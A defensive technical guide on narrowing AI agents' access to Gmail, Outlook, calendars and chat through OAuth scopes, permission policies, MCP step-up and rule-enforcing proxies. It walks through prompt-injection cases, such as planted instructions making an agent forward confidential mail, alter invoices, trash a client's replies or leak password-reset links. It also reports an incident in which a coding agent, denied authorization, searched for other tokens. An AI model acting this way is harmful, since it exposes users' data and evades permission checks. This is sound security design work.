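None of the scopes in the table can limit access to a particular label, sender, thread or recipient. The API can filter messages, but the software making the request chooses the filter. According to Google's *Method* reference for listing messages, the `labelIds` argument selects messages by label, and `q` accepts the same terms as Gmail's search box, such as `from:client@example.com`. A developer can build a tool that always adds one of these filters, but the token also works for requests without them.

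Sending has the same gap. Gmail delivers a message to the addresses in its To, Cc and Bcc headers, which the agent writes.

The add-on scopes work differently. When a user opens a message and starts the add-on, Gmail gives the add-on the message's identifier and a temporary access token. The add-on passes this token to Gmail when it asks for the message. Google's *Scopes*, a guide for add-on developers, describes three levels of reading, whose names all begin with `gmail.addons.current.message`:

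- `metadata` covers details of the open message, such as its subject and recipients.
- `action` covers the content of the open message, after the user does something such as choosing a menu item.
- `readonly` covers the open message and the other messages in its thread.

The names are misleading because `readonly` gives access to more messages than `action`. For the contract task, `action` should be enough unless the agent needs the earlier messages.

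The fourth add-on scope, `gmail.addons.current.action.compose`, is for writing drafts and replies. Google's description of the scope also mentions sending, but the scope is listed on Google's reference page for creating a draft and not on the pages for sending a draft or sending a message directly. If those lists are complete, the add-on can prepare the reply but the user has to press "Send".

Developers have to request these scopes by name. Otherwise, Apps Script, Google's platform for writing add-ons, scans the code and assigns scopes automatically, and these may include `mail.google.com`.

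### Microsoft's mail permissions

Microsoft Graph has four main permissions for an agent that works with a signed-in user's mail:

- `Mail.ReadBasic` covers senders, subjects and similar details, but not bodies, previews or attachments.
- `Mail.Read` covers everything in the mailbox.
- `Mail.ReadWrite` also allows creating, changing and deleting messages, but not sending them.
- `Mail.Send` allows sending, and saving a copy in the Sent Items folder.

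Microsoft's permission names consist of a resource, an operation and an optional constraint on how far the access extends. SharePoint has `Selected` permissions, which narrow access, but Microsoft's permissions reference lists none for mail. The constraints for mail widen access instead. For example, `Mail.Read.Shared` adds the mailboxes that other people have shared with the user.

Unlike Gmail's ordinary scopes, Microsoft's separate drafting from sending. An agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` can read the client's message and save a reply in the drafts folder, but Microsoft will block it from sending the reply.

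An agent with `Mail.ReadWrite` can also delete mail and, for now, rewrite messages the user has already received. Planted instructions could make it change the bank details in an invoice that arrived last week. Microsoft's *Breaking Change Ahead* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026, an app will need one of the `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite` permissions to change the subject, body or recipients of anything except a draft. An administrator has to approve these permissions. Agents that only write drafts can keep using `Mail.ReadWrite`.

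The four delegated permissions don't generally require administrator consent in Microsoft's reference, but an organisation's policy can require it. The default policy has blocked employees from approving `Mail.ReadBasic` and `Mail.ReadWrite` since November 2025, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*. Microsoft (2026) extended the policy to contacts and tasks, starting in June. Employees can still approve certain popular mail programs themselves, and their earlier consents remain valid. Under this policy, someone connecting a new agent to their mail will usually have to ask an administrator, who can approve or refuse the request but can't limit it to one folder.

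### Confining an app to chosen mailboxes

An agent that works without a signed-in user, such as one that answers mail sent to a shared contracts address, needs application permissions. By default, these cover every mailbox in the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that an app with `Mail.Send` can send from the mailboxes of executives and finance staff.

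An administrator can narrow this in Exchange Online, the mail system in Microsoft 365. The procedure in Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* has three main steps: register the app with Exchange, define a set of mailboxes, and assign the app a role over that set. (Microsoft calls the set a "management scope", which has nothing to do with OAuth scopes.) For the contracts agent, the commands might be:

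```
New-ServicePrincipal -AppId AGENT_APP_ID
    -ObjectId AGENT_OBJECT_ID -DisplayName "contract-agent"

New-ManagementScope -Name "Contract mailboxes"
    -RecipientRestrictionFilter "CustomAttribute1 -eq 'contracts'"

New-ManagementRoleAssignment -App AGENT_OBJECT_ID
    -Role "Application Mail.Read"
    -CustomResourceScope "Contract mailboxes"
```

Each role can have its own set of mailboxes, so an agent could read five mailboxes and send from only one.

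The new role doesn't limit an app that still has the ordinary `Mail.Read` application permission in Entra ID. Exchange adds the role to the app's existing permissions, so the app can read every mailbox until an administrator removes `Mail.Read`. Microsoft's test command, `Test-ServicePrincipalAuthorization`, doesn't catch this mistake because it ignores permissions from Entra ID. It can report that a mailbox is out of bounds when the agent can still read it. A better test is to request a message from a forbidden mailbox with the agent's own token.

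Exchange can also take from 30 minutes to two hours to apply a change, with the longest delays for apps in constant use. The test command shows the new setting immediately, so its result can be misleading during that time. An administrator shouldn't rely on this method to stop a misbehaving agent.

In its permissions reference, Microsoft still recommends an older tool, Application Access Policies, which directly restricts the permissions in Entra ID. The Exchange roles replace this tool, and Microsoft describes how to move an existing group of mailboxes from the policies to the roles.

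Google's equivalent of an application permission is domain-wide delegation, which lets a service account (an account that belongs to software) act as the organisation's users. The administrator who authorizes the account chooses its scopes but not which mailboxes they cover, so a service account approved for `gmail.readonly` can read any employee's mail. An agent that serves one person or one shared address should instead get consent from that account alone. One Gmail scope, `gmail.settings.sharing`, does require delegation. It controls sensitive settings, including who else can manage the user's mail, and an agent that handles messages doesn't need it.

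Neither service can therefore limit an agent to part of a mailbox, but an organisation can control what the mailbox contains. It can create a separate mailbox for the agent and have staff forward only the messages the agent should handle. The agent can then read everything in its mailbox without seeing anyone's private correspondence. A person using Gmail can do the same with a second account. However, the agent's replies come from a different address, which may confuse recipients, and strangers can write to the new mailbox unless someone blocks them.

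### Reading, drafting and sending

Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a customer's message for her team. The message contains an instruction to delete all the user's email. If the agent holds only `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, Gmail will refuse the deletion. But it will still let the agent forward her confidential mail to a stranger, because those scopes allow reading and sending. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, which limits an agent by scope, can't prevent further calls within the same scope.

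The damage depends mostly on which abilities the agent has together.

| The agent can | Gmail | Microsoft Graph | What planted instructions could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` | Find secrets, but get them out only through another tool |
| Send | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` | Deceive people in the user's name, without access to the mailbox |
| Read and draft | Add-on scopes only | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Prepare a harmful reply and hope the user sends it. On Graph, also delete or alter mail |
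| Read and send | `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send` | Forward any message to anyone |

Drafts protect the user only if someone checks them. An agent could add a Bcc recipient that the user overlooks, or change a message that the user left half-finished and later sends without rereading.

Google's MCP server for Gmail lets agents search mail, read threads, apply labels and create drafts, but it has no tool for sending. This limit is only in the tools, because the setup instructions request a token with the scopes `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, and the second of these allows sending. As with Google's Drive server, software that obtained the token could probably get round the tools' limits, here by sending mail directly.

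Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a similar Outlook connector, explains that the connector requests `Mail.ReadWrite` and deliberately leaves out `Mail.Send`. Microsoft will therefore refuse to send mail with its token, whichever program holds it, which is the stronger protection against leaks by mail. However, the connector also requests `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared`, so a successful attack could delete or alter messages in mailboxes that colleagues have shared with the user.

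An agent can also do harm by labelling mail. Google's *MCP Reference* lists `TRASH` and `SPAM` among the labels an agent can use, and a label added to a thread also applies to messages that arrive in it later. Planted instructions might therefore lead an agent to hide a client's future replies by adding one of these labels to the thread, even though the server has no tool for deleting anything.

Google advises users not to have agents process emails from unverified sources. This is sound advice, but following it would rule out much of what people want a mail agent for. Emails from known senders can also be unsafe, since someone may have broken into their account.

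### Access for the contract task

The table compares three ways to handle the task's mail.

| | What the task needs | Gmail, ordinary scopes | Gmail, add-on | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.send` | The add-on's `action` scope for reading, and its scope for drafts | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Reading | One message and its attachment | All messages and settings | The open message | All messages |
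| Writing | One reply to the client | Any message to anyone | Drafts, which the user sends | Drafts, which the user sends, and changes to other messages |
| Time | Once | Until someone withdraws the access | While the user works with the add-on | Until someone withdraws the access |

The add-on is by far the best fit for the task. The user chooses the message by opening it, and approves the recipient and text by pressing "Send". But the developer has to build the agent as an add-on, the user has to be at the computer, and the add-on can't search for messages the user hasn't opened. If the language model runs on an outside server, the add-on may also need the `script.external_request` scope to contact it. Google's scopes can't control what happens to the message once it reaches that server.

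On Microsoft Graph, the alternative to `Mail.ReadWrite` is `Mail.Read` with `Mail.Send`. Neither grant includes everything in the other, as with the competing minimal grants that Xu counted. `Mail.ReadWrite` protects better against leaks, while the pair protects the mailbox from changes. For a confidential contract, `Mail.ReadWrite` is usually the better choice, provided the user reads each draft and the organisation backs up its mail.

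If the user will review the reply anyway, the agent needs only read permission. It can show the reply on the screen for the user to copy into the mail program. For a single message, the user can save the email and its attachment and give them to the agent, which then needs no access to the mailbox. This takes the user a minute, so it makes sense for a one-off contract but not for forty messages a day.

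### Finer permissions for calendars and chat

The same companies divide access more finely in other products. Suppose the client's email also asks for a meeting. An agent can propose a time using only Google Calendar's `calendar.events.freebusy` scope, which shows when people are available but not what they are doing. This scope also leaves little opportunity for a stranger to plant instructions by sending an invitation, because the agent can't read event titles or descriptions.

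Cronofy, a scheduling company, offers a connection that needs only this scope, `calendar.calendarlist.readonly` and the two scopes that identify the user. Other Cronofy connections request the full `calendar` scope.

If the agent has to create the meeting, Google has several intermediate choices:

| Scope | What the agent can work on |
|---|---|
| `calendar.events` | Events on every calendar the user can access |
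| `calendar.events.owned` | Events on calendars the user owns |
| `calendar.app.created` | Events on calendars the app has created |
| `calendar.addons.current.event.write` | The event the user has open in an add-on |

The third resembles `drive.file`. According to *Gmail, Calendar, and Drive permissions*, an independent list of Google's scopes, it also lets the app create such calendars. An agent could put its proposed meetings in a separate calendar, and the user could copy the good ones across, which would keep mistakes out of the main calendar. The `calendar` scope itself is worth withholding because it also covers sharing and permanently deleting calendars.

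In Microsoft Teams, an app's access can be limited to a single team or chat, so it doesn't need a permission for the whole organisation. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains this mechanism, called resource-specific consent, with the example of a person who owns two teams and lets an app into one without affecting the other. For AI-generated insights about meetings, Microsoft's reference lists `OnlineMeetingAiInsight.Read.All`, which covers all online meetings, and `OnlineMeetingAiInsight.Read.Chat`, which covers only those where the app is installed. Microsoft marks even the narrower permission as requiring an administrator's consent, so a team owner can't always decide alone.

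In September 2025, Longo and colleagues found about 2,800 apps with descriptions in the Teams store, and 347 of them listed resource-specific permissions. More apps may use these permissions, because Microsoft's stores disclose permissions inconsistently. Even so, an administrator shouldn't assume that a Teams app is limited in this way.

Slack limits a bot's access by both scopes and channel membership. It has separate scopes for reading messages in public channels (`channels:history`), private channels (`groups:history`), direct messages (`im:history`) and group direct messages (`mpim:history`). A bot with `channels:history` can read only the public channels it belongs to. To keep an agent to one public channel, an administrator can give it a bot token with `channels:history` and `chat:write`, and invite it to only that channel.

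Some scopes let a bot reach public channels it hasn't joined. It can list them with `channels:read`, post in them with `chat:write.public`, and add itself to them with `channels:join`, so invitations no longer control which public channels it is in. A user token is also a poor choice here, because it lets the agent see the conversations the user belongs to, within the token's scopes.

Slack still limits access to what a task needs much more closely than Gmail does. Colleagues can see the bot in the channel's member list and remove it when the work is finished.

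### Why mail is harder to divide

A user can pick a file because it already exists, but mail agents often have to handle messages that nobody has written yet. Someone who asks an agent to handle a client's questions about a contract this month can't select those messages in advance, and selecting each one as it arrives would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Even with existing mail, the user may not remember which of twenty messages contains the agreed price.

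Chat channels solve this problem because new messages arrive in a place with a known purpose, whereas an inbox mixes the client's questions with medical results, bank statements and messages from strangers.

A permission based on a rule could help, such as one covering a single label, or all mail to and from one address, including future messages. Gmail can already filter by both, so this seems technically feasible. An agent limited to a label must not be able to apply that label, or it could give itself access to any message. A rule based on the sender would miss mail from a colleague of the client who writes from another address, and might let in a forged message. These problems call for careful design, but they don't justify giving every mail agent the whole mailbox.

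Password resets are the strongest reason for such a permission. Many websites let anyone who can read a person's email take over that person's account. An attacker can enter the user's address on a site's "forgotten password" page, then use planted instructions to make the agent find the reset link and pass it on. The agent doesn't need permission to send mail if it can put the link in a shared file or a public pull request. A permission that covered only the client's messages would stop this, because the reset link comes from someone else.

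`gmail.metadata` and `Mail.ReadBasic` keep an agent from seeing reset links in message bodies, but both show subject lines, where some websites put login codes. Neither works for the contract task, because the agent has to read what the client wrote. A user who gives an agent access to a whole mailbox can reduce the danger by using a different email address to recover important accounts, and by protecting those accounts with a second login step that doesn't rely on email.

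## Asking for permission and setting how long it lasts

An app can request every permission it might need when the user first connects it, or start with a few and request more as needed. In the contract task, the agent has to read mail at the start but has nothing to send until it has written the reply. If it waits until then to ask for `gmail.send`, the user can read the reply before deciding whether to grant the permission. The agent also won't yet be able to send mail when it reads the client's email, which matters if the email contains planted instructions.

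Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, a guide for developers, recommends requesting scopes one at a time, when a task needs them, and explaining the reason to the user first. Many agents instead request all their scopes at the start.

### Why developers request everything at once

The developer of an agent doesn't know which tasks users will give it, so the only request sure to be sufficient is one for every permission the agent might need. As InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* points out, an agent that only checks the status of orders doesn't need authority to issue refunds, but that request would include it.

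A missing permission also causes more trouble for an agent than for an ordinary app. An app's user has just clicked a button and can answer a consent screen, but an agent may turn out to lack a scope halfway through an overnight job and have to wait until morning. Users complain to the developer about stalled jobs but rarely about unused permissions, which do no visible harm until there is an attack or a mistake.

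Sometimes an agent gets broad access without anyone deciding to give it. WunderGraph's software combines a business's APIs and offers them to agents through an MCP server. *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*, by Ahmet Soormally of WunderGraph, reports that the first version of that server gave every agent every tool, so an assistant that only read statistics had the same access as an administrator's agent.

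### Granting part of a request

OAuth lets a service issue a token with fewer scopes than the app requested. Depending on what the app requests, Google shows users a checkbox for each scope so they can grant only some of them. Sign-in scopes (`email`, `profile` and `openid`) only identify the user, and Google counts them separately from other scopes.

| Sign-in scopes | Other scopes | Does the user see checkboxes? |
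|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | None | No |
| 1 to 3 | 1 or more | Yes, for the other scopes |
| None | 1 | No |
| None | 2 or more | Yes |

Without checkboxes, the user has to accept or refuse the whole request. The checkboxes appear when an agent requests `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` together, so users who would rather send replies themselves can decline `gmail.send`.

Google exempts apps from the checkboxes if a company's administrator has marked them as trusted or if they have domain-wide delegation. It has gradually extended the checkboxes to software written in Apps Script, including all chat apps from 20 January (Google, 2026). The change applies only to new grants, so an app that a user approved earlier keeps all its scopes.

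According to *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022), Google treats every scope as optional. A developer can't specify which scopes an app needs to work, so the app has to handle whatever combination the user grants.

Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services for websites, introduced a different arrangement in 2026. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez, in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*, explain that the developer marks which scopes users may decline. In their example, an app has registered four scopes:

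| Scope | Marked as |
|---|---|
| `user-details.read` | Required |
| `workers-scripts.write` | Required |
| `workers-kv-storage.write` | Optional |
| `zone.read` | Optional |

If the app requests all four scopes, the user can decline either or both optional ones. If it requests only `workers-scripts.write` and `zone.read`, the consent screen shows only those two, and the user can decline `zone.read`. The user has to grant a required scope only if the app requests it.

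Vargas and colleagues had MCP servers in mind, which may request broad access because an agent could in theory use all of it. But users can decline part of that access only if the developer has marked some of it as optional. Otherwise, they still have to grant all of it or none. The app also gets everything it requested unless the user deselects something. Google's rule protects users better against careless developers, while Cloudflare's makes it harder to break an app by accident.

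Since April, Cloudflare has also let users with several accounts choose which of them an app may use, according to its *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026). Checkboxes for scopes can't limit an app to particular objects in this way. A user who declines `gmail.send` but accepts `gmail.readonly` still lets the app read the whole mailbox.

### What an agent should do when the user declines

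The agent needs to check which scopes it received before it plans its work. If the user declined `gmail.send`, Google's reply might look like this:

```
{
  "access_token": "ya29.EXAMPLE",
  "expires_in": 3599,
  "scope": "https://www.googleapis.com/auth/gmail.readonly",
  "token_type": "Bearer"
}
```

The agent can still read the email, do the file and code work, and show the reply on screen for the user to send. Google tells developers to switch off the features that a declined scope supported, and to ask for the scope again only after the user clearly shows that they intend to use those features. An agent should therefore wait until the user asks it to send mail, and not ask again just because its own plan includes sending.

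Some tools make it harder to ask for only the missing scope. In Apps Script, the function `requireScopes` stops a chat app that lacks a scope, but then prompts the user again for all the app's scopes. Google describes another function, `getAuthorizationInfo`, that lets a developer check for one scope and send the user a private link to grant it.

An agent that is denied access may look for another way to get it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a coding agent hit an authorization error partway through a task. It searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Stating in the error message that the user declined may make the agent less likely to treat the missing scope as a fault to work around.

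### Step-up authorization in MCP

MCP's procedure for getting more scopes during a task is called step-up authorization. In the July 2026 version of the specification, it works like this:

1. The agent's software (the MCP client) calls a tool with a token that lacks a necessary scope.
2. The tool server refuses the call and names the scopes it needs:

   ```
   HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
   WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
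       scope="files:write"
   ```

3. The client adds those scopes to the ones it requested before and starts the authorization flow again with the combined list.
4. It repeats the call with the new token. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client should treat the failure as permanent.

Under the Model Context Protocol, servers should name all the scopes a call needs in one reply, so that users don't have to approve them one by one. The server may also base the required scopes on the call's arguments. For example, a file server could require one scope for writing to a project folder and another for writing to the company's accounts, even though both calls use the same method.

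The client's list of scopes never shrinks, because the procedure has no step for removing one. The procedure can also bring back a scope the user has declined, because the step that combines the lists uses the scopes the client previously *requested*, although another passage in the specification refers to those previously *granted*. If the user has declined `gmail.send`, a client that follows the step literally will request it again the next time it needs an unrelated scope, which conflicts with Google's advice. Developers should build the list from the granted scopes.

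Step-up also protects the user only if a person or a rule can block a request. Soormally presents it as a way for agents to get missing scopes without involving a human. That is convenient for routine work, but if the authorization server approves every request automatically, planted instructions can lead the agent to request more access and get it.

### What went wrong in WunderGraph's test

Soormally tried to give each tool its own scope and tested the result with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library. As Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* recounts, the agent connected with `employees:read` and listed the employees without trouble. Then it tried to update one employee's record, and the browser kept opening to ask for authorization:

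1. The server refused the update and named `employees:write`.
2. The client requested `employees:write` alone, replacing its earlier scope instead of adding to it.
3. The new token allowed writing but no longer allowed reading.
4. The next call that needed `employees:read` failed, so the client requested that scope alone and lost `employees:write`.

The small coding mistake reflected a conflict between two standards. The MCP specification of the time called for servers to name both the scopes the client already held and the new ones. Jones and Hardt's 2012 standard for bearer tokens calls for servers to name the scope necessary for the requested resource. WunderGraph's server followed the 2012 standard, but the client relied on the server to supply the complete list.

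Soormally argued that the client should keep track of the scopes it has collected, because it already has that record and the server has only the requirements for each call. A server that had to repeat the client's existing scopes would need to inspect every token, and its replies would no longer show which scopes the call itself required. The July 2026 specification adopts this division of work. For older clients, WunderGraph added a setting that makes its server include the existing scopes in its replies.

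In April 2026, WunderGraph's documentation warned that most MCP clients, including Anthropic's Claude Code, did not yet support step-up. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that adding a scope seemed to require logging out and connecting again. When a client requires this, its users have a practical reason to approve everything at the start.

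WunderGraph's server also has to choose what to ask for when several sets of scopes would work. It picks the set with the fewest scopes missing from the agent's token. In one of Soormally's examples, a tool needs either `read:fact`, `read:employee` and `read:private` together, or `read:all` alone. If the agent already holds `read:employee` and `read:private`, each set is missing one scope, and the server asks for `read:fact` because that set comes first in its list. But as in the mail example, counting scopes favours the broad one when the agent holds none of them. The agent would be told to request `read:all`, because that set is missing one scope and the other is missing three.

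### Whether asking step by step leads to too much access

An agent that acquires scopes one call at a time might end up with more access than if it had known the whole task in advance. Xu tested this on 23,448 synthetic workflows, each made of two to eight methods from one of 397 Google APIs. A program that took the narrowest minimal option at every step finished with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of workflows. A program that took the widest minimal option each time exceeded the whole-workflow minimum in 5.5%.

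For Google's services, a developer loses almost nothing by waiting to ask for permission. Xu attributes this to Google's scopes being finely divided and often nested. Microsoft's permissions overlap differently, and far more tasks there have competing minimal grants, so early choices could matter more. Xu couldn't run the test on Microsoft Graph because its published table lacks the necessary structure.

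The workflows also stay within one API, while the contract task involves three services. The program always found the narrowest option, but Xu's language models often failed to do so when they saw only the permission names, so an agent that chooses its own scopes could do worse than these results suggest.

### How long access lasts

Google's access tokens last about an hour, but a refresh token can keep an agent connected for years, even after the user signs out. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the user's browser session starts the authorization but doesn't affect the refresh token afterwards.

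A forum post, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes Google's reasons why a token might stop working:

- The user has revoked access.
- Nobody has used the token for six months.
- The user has changed passwords and the token includes Gmail scopes.
- The account has exceeded a limit on tokens.

An agent that runs every night will never reach the six-month limit. According to this list, a user who changes passwords after a suspected break-in also cuts off an agent that reads mail, but not one that can access only Drive.

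Apps still in Google's testing mode can lose access much sooner. Unified.to, which sells software for connecting apps, warns developers that these apps' refresh tokens can expire after seven days. The short expiry is inconvenient for a finished product but useful for limiting an agent's access while someone tries it out.

The simplest way to keep access short is not to request a refresh token. Google issues one when the app sets `access_type` to `offline`, but the default is `online`. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can request one by adding the scope `offline_access`, if the authorization server supports it. Under MCP, tool servers should not list this scope among those they require, because no tool needs a refresh token to work. The contract task takes minutes, so its agent doesn't need one.

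Longer jobs may need a refresh token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents can keep working long after the user's last interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important. A program outside the agent can hold the refresh token, give the agent one access token at a time, and stop supplying tokens when the job ends.

Google advises apps to request scopes gradually and to use the setting `include_granted_scopes`, which makes each new token also cover the scopes the user granted earlier. GMass, which makes an email tool, complains that without this setting an app has to manage several tokens. For an agent, separate tokens are an advantage. The outside program could provide a token for reading while the agent studies the client's email, and later replace it with one that can only send. The agent could then never search the mailbox and send mail at the same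 time. It could still send out whatever it had already read, because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, information stays in an agent's context after the access that produced it has ended.

When the task is over, the user or the outside program should revoke the access rather than the agent, which might fail before doing so or follow instructions not to. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) explains that any call with a revoked Google token returns an error. Both users and company administrators can revoke an app's access. A fine-grained GitHub token set to last one day expires without anyone having to revoke it.

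Parkinson and colleagues propose making all extra access temporary. An agent would start with a small baseline and borrow further permissions from a limited budget, and each loan would end automatically. Borrowing would cost more as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination. Their example of such a combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something:

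```
multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already held)

one of the three:     1.5
two of the three:     3
all three:            refused
```

The contract task shows how strict this would be. Once the agent has read a confidential email from outside, it holds two of the three, so it couldn't send the reply, save the attachment or change the code in the same session. The user would have to do those steps or pass the necessary details to a fresh agent. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal and leave open whether it would be useful in practice.

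### Prompts that people stop reading

Asking for narrow permissions at the right moment helps only if the user considers each request. In an Anthropic article cited by Parkinson and colleagues, John Hughes reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. He describes "approval fatigue" as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Those prompts appear before the agent runs a command or changes a file, so users see them far more often than OAuth consent screens. The approval rate also doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands may have been safe.

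An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own projects, so the overall rate may be too low. That doesn't explain the decline during a session, since the environment stayed the same. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

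Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor solutions, but users were clearly reading them. A few requests that each describe a meaningful piece of work therefore seem better than many small ones.

Too many prompts can also lead users to grant more access than a single broad request would have given. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

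For the contract task, four requests would be enough:

| When the agent asks | What the user sees | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The task and the message concerned | `gmail.readonly`, without a refresh token |
| Before saving the attachment | The file's name and destination | `drive.file` |
| Before changing the code | The repository and the proposed line | A GitHub token for that repository |
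| When the reply is ready | The full text and the recipient | `gmail.send`, without a refresh token |

This is reasonable for one contract, but a user with forty such messages a day would soon stop reading the requests. That user would do better to let the agent read messages and draft replies under one longer grant, and to send the replies personally. Even with a single contract, the user approves one reply to one client, but the last request gives the agent a token that can send any message to anyone for the next hour.

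## Adding limits that the service does not offer

Gmail has no scope that limits an agent to sending one reply to one client, but a proxy can add that limit. A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the service and forwards only the calls its rules allow. It holds the broad token that Gmail issues, so the agent never receives it.

### How a call passes through a proxy

For the mail part of the contract task, the arrangement works like this:

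1. The user connects the mail account to the proxy through the ordinary OAuth flow, and the proxy stores the tokens.
2. The user or the developer writes rules for the task before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. The proxy gives the agent a session credential, a random string that works only at the proxy. Gmail wouldn't accept it.
4. The agent sends each call to the proxy with this credential.
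5. The proxy checks the method and its arguments against the rules. If no rule allows the call, the proxy refuses it.
6. If a rule does allow it, the proxy replaces the session credential with the real token and forwards the call.
7. Gmail checks the token's scopes as usual and replies. The proxy can remove parts of the reply before passing it on.

Someone who steals the session credential can make only the calls that the rules allow, and only until the job ends.

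Some products hide the token from the agent but don't check the agent's calls. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the agent a stand-in value and adds the real credential to each request from outside the isolated environment. The cloud service described in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* does the same. Its settings control which hosts can receive a secret and whether it can go in a request's headers or body, but not which calls the agent makes. An agent with a stand-in for a mail token could therefore still delete mail if the token's scopes allowed it. The agent can also see any new token it obtains with the hidden secret, so Anthropic tells developers to make that exchange themselves.

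Hiding credentials from an agent is still worthwhile. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which an audit had found credentials scattered through settings files, some readable by every user of the machine. A proxy beside each agent now holds the credentials and limits the rate, destination and size of requests. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a threat analysis, finds that three threats remain serious even when the agent never sees a secret. It recommends a check outside the model on each request's host, method, path and contents.

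### What the rules can limit

| Limit | Example | What the proxy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Send, but don't delete | Recognise which method a request uses |
| Objects | One message or folder | Compare identifiers with a list |
| Arguments | The client as sole recipient | Read the values in each call |
| Responses | Only the client's messages in search results | Read and edit the service's reply |
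| Number of calls | One reply | Keep a count between calls |

AWS's *Policy Overview*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, gives an example of a proxy, which AWS calls a gateway, checking the arguments of a call. An agent asks to refund $450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a signed login token and the amount from the agent's call. It allows the refund because a rule permits this user to make refunds below $500. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permits it. Planted instructions could change the amount in the call, but not the identity or the limit.

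AWS writes these rules in the Cedar language. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations, which keeps decisions fast and predictable. Without stateful operations, a Cedar rule can't count calls by itself. To allow only one reply, another part of the system has to record whether the agent has already sent it.

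*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a rule language that keeps such counts. In its example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The rules require the address to come from a designated directory and the text to come from a program that removes the private fields. They allow the agent only one attempt, which counts even if sending fails. This is inconvenient but sensible, because a mail service can report an error after it has sent the message.

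*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a proxy that applies its rules to the service's reply as well as the call, down to individual records and fields. The paper also warns that leaving a tool off the list an agent sees isn't enough, because the agent may still be able to call it. AWS's gateway hides tools that its rules would always block, but it also checks every call.

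### Rules for the client's email

Suppose the proxy holds a token with `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. In an invented notation, the rules for the contract task could be:

```
refuse every tool and every argument not listed here

get_message
    id = 1842
    return only sender, subject, body and attachment name

get_attachment
    message = 1842
    attachment = 1

reply
    conversation = the one containing message 1842
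    to = client@example.com
    cc, bcc, attachments = none
    text = up to 3,000 characters
    attempts = 1
```

These rules fit the task much more closely than any Gmail scope does. The agent can't search the mailbox, read a password-reset link in another message, or write to a stranger.

The proxy provides the `reply` tool. Gmail's method takes a complete message with its address headers, and if the proxy accepted the same input, it would have to interpret those headers exactly as Gmail does. It is safer for the proxy to accept only the text and write the headers itself. The client's address should come from the user or the user's contacts, because an attacker can put a different reply address in the email.

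The rules can't check whether the text is about the contract, and the length limit only reduces how much code the agent could copy into the reply. A user who needs to rule out off-topic text or copied code still has to read the reply before it goes out.

For an agent that handles the client's mail all month, the rule could allow any message from the client's address instead of only message 1842. The proxy would add that address to every search and drop any other messages from the results. The agent couldn't bypass this filter by calling Gmail directly.

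The same proxy could itself copy the attachment from Gmail to the project folder, so that the agent has no chance to alter it. It could also allow commits to a new branch but refuse merges, which no GitHub token can do.

### MiniScope as a proxy

MiniScope uses a solver to find the smallest set of scopes for a task and also enforces that limit. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of its proposed calls. If the plan requires a new scope, the user can refuse it or allow it once, for the current session, or always. MiniScope discards the session's permissions when the session ends. The agent never holds the user's real credentials.

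Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to reply to an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. Deletion needs a broader scope, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse.

MiniScope would not have stopped an instruction to forward mail to a stranger, because it checks the scope but not the recipient. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a later version could read the arguments in the plan and, for example, limit a Slack message to one channel. They left this out to avoid asking users too many questions. Fixed rules avoid some of these questions because the user approves the client's address only once.

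In tests, MiniScope added 1–6% to the time an agent took, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per request, not counting the time users spend deciding. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, requests took two to four times as long as with no checks.

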